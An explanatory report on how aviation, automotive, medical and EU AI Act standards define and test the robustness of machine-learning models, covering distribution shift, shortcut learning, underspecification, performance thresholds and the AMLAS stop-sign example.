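# Robustness requirements for machine-learning training data and models in safety standards, and whether they produce generalisation

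## What robustness and generalisation mean, and why a good test score is not enough

A safety standard is a published set of requirements that a manufacturer must meet, and an assessor must check, before a product that could hurt people goes into use. For conventional software, the requirements describe what the program must do, and engineers can compare the code with them line by line. This works poorly for machine learning, because a training procedure derives the rule for recognising a stop sign or flagging a tumour from examples, and nobody writes it down. Standards for such systems therefore set requirements for the examples and the finished model, and nearly all of them require the model to be robust, meaning roughly that it keeps working when its inputs differ from those it learned from. The developer usually presents the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system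 is acceptably safe in a given use. Whether robustness requirements lead to models that work in new conditions depends a good deal on what people mean by robustness and what they measure.

### Learning from examples

Most of the models in question come from supervised learning. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set it out, the developer starts with n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is the right answer, or label. For road signs, x might be the pixel values of a video frame (over six million numbers in high definition) and y a word such as "stop". Some unknown function f connects inputs to labels, and the aim is to find a function h, the model, that approximates f. A loss function scores how far h(x) lies from y, and ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts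 the model's parameters to make the average loss over the examples small:

training error = (1/n) × [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

People who use a model care about its expected loss on new inputs. A model with enough parameters can reach zero training error by memorising the examples, so a low training error does not show how well the model will perform on new ones. Developers therefore hold some data back and measure the error there. If a model gets 2% of its training images wrong and 5% of the held-back images, the gap is three percentage points. A model generalises if it performs about as well on inputs not used in training as on those that were.

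One held-back set is not enough, because developers use its scores to make choices, and each choice makes the set a little less reliable for measuring performance. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate models that are each right 90% of the time in the long run, and tests each on 500 images. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 points in either direction, so the best of the 20 will score around 92.5% if their errors are independent. The team picks that model and reports 92.5%, but on 500 fresh images it will most likely score about 90%.

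Paterson and colleagues' method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), deals with this by splitting the data according to who may see it and when.

| Data | Who uses it | What for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Development team | Setting the model's parameters |
| Validation data | Development team | Comparing settings during training |
| Internal test data | Development team | Deciding whether a candidate is fit for release |
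| Verification data | People independent of the development team | Judging the finished model against its requirements |

The word "validation" is ambiguous. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out in *Implementing requirements using ML* that in machine learning it means frequent checks that developers run themselves to tune the training, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether the system meets its users' needs. A claim that a model "passed validation" could mean either, so it does not by itself show that the model was independently assessed.

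Paterson and colleagues want development data to cover the relevant conditions and contain enough examples of each class, but they want verification data to lean towards realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. Because these cases are harder, a model may well score lower on good verification data than on its internal test, and the lower score does not by itself show that the model generalises badly.

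### The conditions of use, and how they shift

Any claim about how a system performs in new conditions must specify which conditions it covers. Engineers call the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD). For a driver-assistance camera, the ODD might include public roads in one country, day and night, and rain up to a certain intensity, but exclude snow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that an AI system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

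If an ODD omits a condition, such as low sun on a wet road, nobody will test for it, and the robustness claim will not cover it. Paterson and colleagues say that how to assure an ODD is complete is still being researched. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that the ODD is central to EASA's approach, but that developers get no further guidance on how to define one.

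Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians distinguish the main kinds by which part of the relation between inputs x and labels y has changed.

Sometimes only the inputs change, which is called covariate shift. For example, a sign detector trained on summer images might be used in winter. The images look different, but a stop sign under grey light is still a stop sign, so the correct answer for each image does not change.

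The frequency of the classes can also change while the examples within each class look the same (label shift, or prior shift). Take a screening model that catches 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the model's alarms are correct. In a general practice where 1% have it, only about one alarm in twelve is correct. The model's accuracy is 90% in both places, but a doctor who trusted its alarms as much in the practice as in the clinic would usually be wrong.

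In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, if a health authority lowers the blood-sugar level at which it diagnoses diabetes, readings between the new and old thresholds change label. More test data from before the change would not reveal the model's errors on these readings, because that data has the old labels.

Shift can also happen inside the ODD, under conditions the model's makers promised to handle. If the ODD includes heavy rain but the training data has almost none, the model will face a shift the first time it rains heavily. This is the usual case that a robustness requirement has to address.

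### Three things people call robustness

Standards and guidance use "robustness" for at least three properties, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

The broadest sense of robustness is steady performance across expected conditions. Paterson and colleagues describe it as the ability to perform well when inputs in operation are "different but similar" to the training data, and they expect domain experts to set the range of variation. Performance has to be judged condition by condition, because an average can hide poor results in some conditions. Suppose heavy rain at night makes up 2% of a test set, and a model gets 97% of the other images right but only 60% of these. Its overall score is still 96.3%. The part of the data defined by one such combination of conditions is called a slice.

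Local stability is a narrower, more mathematical property. A model h is stable at an input x if h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ within a small distance ε of x, where distance might mean the largest change to any single pixel. This is a worst-case claim, so one failing x′ disproves it, however unlikely that exact pattern of pixels would be in nature. Engineers can sometimes prove local stability mathematically, which is a large part of its appeal. But a model that answers "stop sign" to every image is also stable, despite being useless, and fog changes a picture by far more than the ε usually used in such proofs. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are mathematically convenient but can lose the meaning that matters for safety.

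Robustness also includes resistance to tampering. An attacker may poison the training data so that the model learns something wrong. An attacker may also alter an input at the time of use so that the model classifies it as the attacker wishes, and security engineers call this evasion. Local stability is some defence against evasion if the attacker makes only small changes, but it is no defence against poisoning, because a poisoned model's wrong answers can also be very stable.

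The European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, ALTAI, puts much of this under one heading, "technical robustness", which covers both changes in the operating environment and the presence of adversarial agents. EASA had to split this heading when it mapped the list onto its own objectives for aviation. It assigned poisoning and evasion to information security, the stability metrics to the requirements for managing the learning process, and the representativeness of data to data management. The split seems right, because different people do these jobs with different tools, and an assessor cannot tell which jobs were done from a single line in a compliance table reading "robustness: demonstrated".

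Some guidance also confuses robustness with generalisation. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, part of a body of knowledge for people who assure robots and autonomous systems, says that an algorithm should be shown to be robust in that it does not perform significantly worse on test data than on training data. This describes the gap between training and test error. Ashmore and colleagues, writing for the same body of knowledge, use "generalisation" for good performance on unseen inputs, as does their 2019 survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*.

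A model that scores 97% on training images and 96% on test images meets York's description of robustness, even if both sets show only dry roads at noon. A model that scores 60% on both also meets it, because the description compares the two scores without setting a minimum. The York page separately calls for training data that covers all operating scenarios, so the dry-roads reading is evidently not the intended one, but an assessor has to work from the wording. Defining robustness separately from generalisation avoids the problem. Robustness then means keeping performance above a stated level while inputs vary within a stated range. The definition needs both the level and the range, and a small gap between training and test error specifies neither.

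### Right for the wrong reason

Even with a more careful split of the data, a model can score well on data it was not trained on and still have learned the wrong thing.

A feature is a property of the input that a model uses to reach its output. To recognise cows in photographs, a model might use the animal's shape, but it might also use the grass that cows usually stand on. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not once the model is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that appears to classify cows well but fails on a cow at the beach because it had relied on the grass.

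Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cows, and 95% of the cows but only 5% of the other animals are standing on grass. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 95% of the time, both on the training photographs and on held-back photographs from the same collection. A model that recognises the cows themselves but is right only 94% of the time would score lower, so the test would pick the wrong model. Adding more photographs from the same collection would only make that choice more certain.

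Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a small scale by training a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three pass a test on images made in the same way, so that test cannot distinguish between them. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing once the researchers removed the link between position and label. People looking at the images assume that shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the training data specified this.

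Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where a model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. They also doubt that larger datasets would solve the problem, because large real-world datasets still contain systematic biases. Developers have ways to train a model not to rely on a shortcut, but they must first know or suspect that it exists.

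### Equal scores, different models

Faulty data, as in the grass example, is one cause of failure, but models trained on the same data can also fail differently from one another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Which model the developer gets may depend only on the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

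In the study's 2020 preprint, the researchers showed this by training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. The 50 models performed almost identically on the ordinary test set, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe a model with inputs changed in some specific way, using ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted versions of the test images. On pixelated images, the mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 24 times as large as on the ordinary test set. A model one standard deviation above the mean classified roughly 22% of the pixelated images correctly and a model one below it roughly 17%, but their ordinary test scores would have given an engineer almost no basis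 for choosing between them.

All 50 models lost more than 50 points on pixelated images because they were trained on clean pictures and tested on damaged ones, and no choice of seed would have avoided that. Underspecification explains only the few points of difference among the models, which come from the seed. Those few points matter most when the average is still acceptable but close to a requirement, because then one seed passes and another fails. A second case in the study is closer to that situation. Ten models trained to grade photographs of the retina varied more in their results on a type of camera absent from the training data than on familiar cameras.

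Later work has mostly extended the finding. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trained sets of models to perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. The number of such models a task allows indicates how far the data is from determining a single solution, and the paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It left the full training of larger models for future research. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists medical imaging, clinical prediction and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) among the fields where stress tests have shown the consequences of underspecification.

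*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) has the most practical implication for anyone comparing products. It builds on work by Christodoulou and colleagues, who estimated that in 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification, and 53% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image), the claim to beat a rival method had more than a 5% chance of being false. Their estimate did not include the variation between seeds. Adding that variation, in simulation, raises the amount of evidence needed before one model can claim to beat another. The paper describes its work as preliminary, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Averaging over many seeds gives a steadier estimate of how well a training method performs, but a hospital or carmaker installs a single model, which may perform better or worse than the average.

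Paterson and colleagues' worked example of AMLAS shows how easily this arises in normal practice. The team trains many candidate detectors, which differ because training is partly random, and finds several that satisfy the safety requirements on the internal test data. It then chooses among them by the balance between missed signs and false alarms. This is sensible, but if the internal test data resembles the training data, two detectors with the same balance may still behave quite differently in fog. This is one reason the separate, harder verification data matters so much.

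So a standard that requires only a high test score doesn't establish which rule the model learned or the range of conditions over which that rule holds. The standard has to include a robustness requirement, which is a testable statement of the performance the model must keep and the range of conditions over which it must keep it. The test data has to include cases where a likely shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, such as the cow on the beach or the X-ray from a new hospital, because only such cases can distinguish the two. The evidence also has to come from the same model that is deployed. If the developer retrains the model with a new seed, the earlier stress tests no longer count as evidence for it, even if the data, code and test score are unchanged.

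## What current standards and rules require of data and models

The documents that cover machine learning in safety-critical products include a few laws, voluntary standards that a regulator may accept as proof of compliance, and guidance that a company can ignore at its own risk. Nearly all of them call for data that represents the conditions of use and for tests on data kept separate from the training data. They rarely set a numerical minimum for the model's performance.

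### Aviation

EASA has published the most detailed objectives. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA describes the paper as a preview of future rules and not as definitive guidance, but it can write the objectives into an individual certification project. The agency does not yet accept models that keep learning in service.

An applicant to EASA must collect data that matches the operational design domain (ODD) and meets written quality requirements, verify the labels, and divide the data into training, validation and test sets. In safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the other two. It should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added for cases such as the edge of the flight envelope. EASA also warns that the old test set may no longer be valid if poor test results lead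 the team to change the data or the training, because the team could then choose its best model using a test set it has already used.

EASA separates two properties of the finished model that people often call robustness. Stability (Objective LM-12) concerns small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and the applicant must verify it across the whole ODD, including edge cases. The size of the fluctuations tested should reflect what occurs in the ODD, so the applicant cannot choose unrealistically small ones. Robustness in adverse conditions (Objective LM-13) calls for tests in fog or snow where the ODD includes them, on inputs from outside the ODD, and on adversarial inputs that might disrupt the model.

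Another objective, LM-11, requires the applicant to analyse how much the result of training changes when the training examples, labels or random starting parameters change. This applies directly to the seed problem, but EASA does not specify which tests to compare the retrained models on. A comparison on ordinary test data would have found almost no difference among the 50 ImageNet models, even though they differed on pixelated pictures.

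EASA also requires a quantified generalisation bound (LM-04), which the applicant must then check against the test data (LM-14). Such a bound is a statement that, with probability above 1 − δ, the gap between the error on the training data and the expected error in operation is smaller than some ε. One formula in the concept paper uses the VC dimension d of the model family, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With n training examples,

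gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

If d = 100,000, a modest figure for a neural network, and δ = 5%, the formula guarantees only that a million examples will keep the gap below about 55 percentage points. To guarantee a gap below one percentage point, the developer would need roughly 12 billion examples. EASA concedes that these bounds are often too loose to use for large models, and suggests deriving a bound from a large test set instead.

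Even a tight bound would apply only to new data drawn in the same way as the original data. EASA therefore treats complete and representative data as a precondition for the bound, and evidence of performance in fog has to come from separate tests in adverse conditions.

The concept paper is slowly becoming regulation. In November 2025 EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March, that the agency had not yet answered them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the guidance to more automated systems and to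 other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

The European body EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International are jointly drafting an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which regulators could accept as a means of compliance. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A year earlier, the committee had aimed for June 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US regulator, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot, which may help explain the delay.

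The standard's first edition will cover only models trained on labelled examples and then frozen. Aviation engineers assign components an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first edition will go no higher than level C, so it will not cover the two most critical levels. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for A and B. It also reports an objection from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the draft focuses too much on how developers build the model and not enough on evaluating the model they deploy.

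According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry which characteristics of a trained model it cares about: how closely its outputs match the expected ones, how it behaves inside and outside its ODD, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to disturbed inputs, and how fully the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants are to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA's objection is reasonable, because a team can follow every step of a process and still get a model that learned a shortcut. But meeting these requirements would not reveal the shortcut either, unless the developer measures expected error separately in conditions where the shortcut fails.

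The FAA has taken one neural network through this kind of procedure. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and deliberately chose a function at the low-risk grade D. The company documented the network's design and ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA then approved a method for showing compliance. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network even though it was a small part of a larger system.

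### Road vehicles

Carmakers work mainly from voluntary standards rather than a single agency's list of objectives. The most important standard for perception is ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works to specification but the software misses a pale lorry against a bright sky. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria set by the manufacturer.

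The search for unknown hazardous scenarios is the closest the standard comes to requiring generalisation, because the team has to look for failures it did not foresee when it collected its data. The manufacturer sets the validation targets that determine how thorough this search must be.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to AI components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. ISO sells the full text, but the public summary lists deriving safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for a safety argument among the subjects covered. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), published in March, is an information report on testing such components and sets no mandatory requirements.

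UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, but the developer sets the thresholds for passing and has to defend them.

### Standards that apply across sectors

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish general documents that sector standards can draw on. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) surveys how AI affects functional safety, the discipline of keeping risk acceptable when electronic systems malfunction. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements for a company to comply with. The two bodies began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn the survey into requirements.

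The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, and surveys statistical, mathematical and empirical ways to assess it. No developer could test a system under "any circumstances", so the definition would need to state a range of circumstances and a level of performance to be testable. Part 2 (2023) gives a method for assessing robustness by mathematical proof, which works best for local stability.

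The ISO/IEC 5259 series provides measures of data quality, such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, and a process for managing it. The measures compare a dataset with a stated need, so if that need omits a condition, they won't show that data for it is missing. An incomplete operational design domain (ODD) has the same weakness.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, and Articles 10 and 15 contain its main requirements for the data and models of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also consider the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system will be used, and look for gaps in the data. For example, a hospital group that trained a model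 in one country and sold it in another would have to consider whether the patients differ.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and their security measures must address poisoned data and adversarial inputs. The Act does not define robustness or specify the appropriate level. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

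Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for drafting these standards. Delays in this work were a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which were to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month.

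Article 108 of the Act applies these requirements to aviation indirectly, by amending the EU's basic aviation law. EASA (2026) describes its proposal NPA 2025-07 as a response to the section of the Act that contains Articles 10 and 15. The proposal's final wording will therefore matter more to an avionics maker than the articles themselves.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its guidance on AI is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade the reviewers by other means. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, recommending test data independent of the training data and results reported by patient subgroup. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) issued ten principles of good machine-learning practice the same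 month. They include using datasets that represent the intended patients, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release.

These documents focus on the patient population more than on disturbed inputs, which suits the way medical models tend to fail. But independent test data will expose a shortcut like the pneumonia model's only if the data comes from other hospitals.

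The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes how the manufacturer intends to update the model, how it will test each update and what result the update must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The manufacturer proposes the required result itself, but does so before it knows how the updated model performs.

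### The safety club's three objectives

Most of these documents state their requirements more fully than the reasons for them, so a voluntary British text is useful for understanding them. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a network of engineers, academics and regulators, wrote SCSC-153B as guidance for autonomous systems in any industry. It discusses each objective and gives examples, which readers are free to replace. The club says the objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

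Objective COM1-3 is that data captures the required algorithm behaviour. The Safety Critical Systems Club reasons that training data acts as an implicit requirement for a learned model, so neither customers nor developers can read it and object. Someone therefore has to argue why the dataset will produce the required behaviour. The club suggests starting with plots of each feature's distribution, measurements of how pairs of features vary together, and a search for outliers and rare subclasses. Such an analysis could have shown that cows and grass tend to appear together, if someone had recorded the background of each photograph.

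The guidance also gives the example of a developer building a recogniser for British traffic signs, who might include signs from continental Europe and beyond. The club says this could make the algorithm more robust, as well as easier to sell abroad, but gives no measurements. If a developer starts from a network that someone else has trained, the argument also has to cover what that network may already contain, such as a hidden backdoor.

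In Objective COM1-4, the club asks for protection against the adverse effects of distribution shift, which at this level it takes to mean mainly detecting the shift. Detection is statistical, so the developer has to trade false alarms against missed shifts. Suppose a camera system checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one normal image in a thousand. It will raise 36 false alarms an hour, enough for a driver to start ignoring them. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real shifts.

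The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that a statistical comparison can mislead in either direction. If a set of readings is spread symmetrically around zero and a wiring fault reverses every sign, the statistics stay the same while every reading becomes wrong. Researchers have also found differences between training and test data that had no visible effect on performance. Developers may deliberately add rare dangerous cases to the training data, which creates an intended mismatch with ordinary operation. A different objective, about the surrounding system, covers what the vehicle should do after an alarm. COM1-4 does not itself require the model to cope with the shift.

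Objective COM2-3 is that developers measure performance objectively. They usually report accuracy, precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds), all on data withheld from training. The club warns about unbalanced data. If two images in a thousand contain a pedestrian, a model that never detects one is 99.8% accurate but has a recall of zero.

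Under COM2-3, the Safety Critical Systems Club sees a benefit in using an entirely independent dataset for at least part of the measurement because it helps protect against shortcuts, though it may cost much more. Elsewhere, the club notes that a neural network can match human performance while using features that people would not notice, and advises anyone who wants human-like analysis to make that an explicit requirement. Both are good advice, but the independent dataset is only an example, so a developer could claim to meet COM2-3 without it.

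COM2-3 covers how to measure performance and leaves the required level to the engineers responsible for the whole system. The other documents do not set a required level either.

| Document | Defines robustness? | Sets a numerical threshold? | Requires evidence of generalisation? | Who judges? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA, Issue 02 | As stability plus performance in adverse conditions | No, the applicant defines acceptable levels | Yes, a quantified bound checked on test data | EASA |
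| ISO 21448 | No, it works with functional insufficiencies | No, the manufacturer sets criteria | Yes, through the search for unknown hazards | The manufacturer |
| UL 4600 | Left to the safety case | No | Where the safety case relies on it | The developer and an independent assessor |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Yes, very broadly | No | No, it contains no requirements | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | No | No, the level must be "appropriate" | Indirectly, through representative data and consistent performance | The provider or an outside body, with later checks by authorities |
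| FDA and IMDRF guidance | Not as a separate property | No general figure | Recommended, on independent test data | In the US, the FDA |
| Safety Critical Systems Club, SCSC-153B | No | No, left to the system level | Yes, on withheld data | Whoever assesses the safety argument |

### Who should set the threshold

An assessor needs a threshold to reject a weak model, but a developer who chooses the threshold can choose one that the model already meets. Suppose 5% of a sign detector's test images show fog, and it finds 95.8% of signs in clear weather and 80% in fog. Its average is just over 95%. A developer who has seen these results can set the requirement at "95% across the operational design domain" and pass, although a minimum of 90% in every weather condition would have failed the same model.

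The developer also defines the operational design domain (ODD), and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* found little guidance to constrain that choice. The developer could exclude fog from the ODD, but then somebody has to make sure the product isn't used in fog. A lenient average, by contrast, could hide poor performance in fog without restricting the product's use. These choices matter a great deal if, as SAE International and EUROCAE put it in their slides, safety in machine learning amounts to performance at thresholds.

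There is also a strong case against requiring the same accuracy of every system. If the altitude adviser gives one bad recommendation in a thousand, the pilot can reject it, and accepting it would probably just waste some fuel. A runway detector that processes ten images a second during a landing and is wrong on one image in a thousand makes an error about once every 100 seconds. A single wrong frame may do no harm, because the system can compare it with neighbouring frames, but thirty wrong frames in a row could be disastrous, and an error rate per image does not distinguish the two patterns. Requiring 99.9% accuracy from both systems would be needlessly strict for the altitude adviser and might be dangerously lax for the runway detector. EASA notes that acceptable levels generally depend on the use case.

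This second argument rules out a single threshold for all models, but it doesn't justify letting each developer choose freely. Aviation has long set fixed limits on failure rates according to the severity of the hazard. Regulators' guidance for large aeroplanes accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and it allows higher rates for failures with milder consequences. Engineers work out from these limits what each component must achieve. EASA keeps this link between hazard and component by requiring applicants to feed the model's measured performance back into the safety assessment. Few perception models come anywhere near such rates alone, so the assessment must also account for backup sensors, other checks and the crew.

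EASA advises applicants to set their requirements before choosing a method for checking that data is representative, so that they do not justify a choice after the fact. The same approach would work for performance thresholds, and the FDA's change plans already apply it to updates.

The last condition for enforcement is an outside assessor with the power to refuse approval. EASA and the FDA can withhold approval if a threshold looks arbitrary. The AI Act is weaker in this respect, because providers assess their own conformity for most of the stand-alone uses it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. These providers can decide what level of robustness is "appropriate", test their own systems against that level and put them on the market. An authority may examine the reasoning afterwards, but unless harmonised standards set more specific criteria, it will have little more than the word "appropriate"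 to assess that reasoning against.

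## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested

Engineers can replace a word like "appropriate" with a number by starting from the harm a product could do and working back to the model. They name a hazard, such as a car driving through a stop sign, and set a limit on how often it may happen. They divide that limit among the vehicle's components and turn the camera software's share into figures they can measure on test images. Finally, they list the conditions in which the figures have to hold.

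Every step rests on assumptions about the world. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) expresses this with the formula D, S ⊨ R, from the software engineers Zave and Jackson. R is the requirement, or what people want to be true (pedestrians can cross safely). S is the specification, or what the machine must do (detect the crossing and brake). D is the set of assumptions about the surroundings (the crossing is visible). The formula means that whenever D and S hold, R must hold. If a parked van hides the crossing, D is false, so the car can meet its specification and still hit someone. An assessor therefore needs the assumptions in writing as well as the specification.

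### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, the method Paterson and colleagues developed at York, organises this work into six stages. The team first establishes what the component does, where it will operate and which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to it, then translates those safety requirements into requirements for the model. The remaining stages cover data, training, verification and deployment, and each contributes part of the safety case. The stages also feed back into one another. If verification shows that the model fails in fog, for example, the team may have to rewrite the robustness requirements and collect more data.

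Teams have applied AMLAS to systems for pedestrian braking, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment advice. AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) proposes a version for models that learn from rewards.

The second stage of AMLAS must produce at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found that AMLAS explains what a team has to demonstrate but not in detail how to write the requirements. Paterson and colleagues themselves list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. Teams therefore have to learn a good deal about writing requirements from the method's worked example.

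### The stop sign

The example begins with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which a team could base on the record of a careful and competent driver. Dividing that by the number of signs the car passes in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the team uses the frame rate and the decision software to work out how many frames must contain a detection. The required detection distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road.

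Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements for the detector from this analysis. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They don't give the intermediate figures, so a reader can follow the reasoning but can't check the 95% figure.

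The 95% can also be read in two ways. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which a camera running at ten frames a second takes about 58 frames. If the requirement applies to each sign separately, the detector may miss the sign in about three of them, which is probably harmless. But if the team pools the frames from all the signs, a detector can also score 95% by detecting nineteen out of twenty signs in all their frames and the twentieth in none.

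For the model, Paterson and colleagues combine the three requirements into a single requirement that mean average precision be at least 0.90. A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws, and the team chooses the minimum score for a box to count as a detection. A higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more missed signs. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall as the cut-off varies, and the "mean" is taken over the classes of object. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently, which is usually measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

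A model can pass this test and still violate the requirements it is meant to check. For example, a detector might find 91% of the signs in the test frames with no false alarms, but miss the other 9% at every cut-off. Its average precision is 0.91, so it passes, but it misses nearly twice the 5% of frames allowed.

Position causes a further problem, because the model requirement uses overlap in pixels and the component requirement uses distance in metres. The overlap threshold is safe only if every box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also has too little overlap. Otherwise, the test will count dangerous errors as correct. Paterson and colleagues would justify the threshold by showing the converse, that every box with too little overlap breaks the 1.2-metre limit. A team would do better to keep the three limits, test each directly, and report mean average precision as an extra summary.

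The robustness requirement then says that the same 0.90 must hold over six factors.

| Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The levels combine to give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 slices. Some will rarely occur, such as thick fog with strong glare, and the example's data requirements cover only the viable ones.

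The wording doesn't specify whether the model must reach 0.90 in every slice or only on average. Suppose it scores 0.95 in 1,600 slices and 0.30 in the other 128. The average is still just above 0.90, although the detector is nearly useless in those 128 slices. Adding "in every viable combination" to the requirement would rule this out. The levels also need definitions, such as visibility in metres and rainfall in millimetres an hour, because two testers could otherwise disagree about whether a picture shows low or medium fog.

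### From a failure rate to a score per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a neural network's permitted miss rate in steps a reader can recompute. The network detects No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing and warns the crew. Because the pilots also watch for the signs, a failure counts as minor, and the safety analysis allows the alert to malfunction about once in a thousand flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system and allows the detector to miss a sign at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per taxi operation, or once in 5,000 operations.

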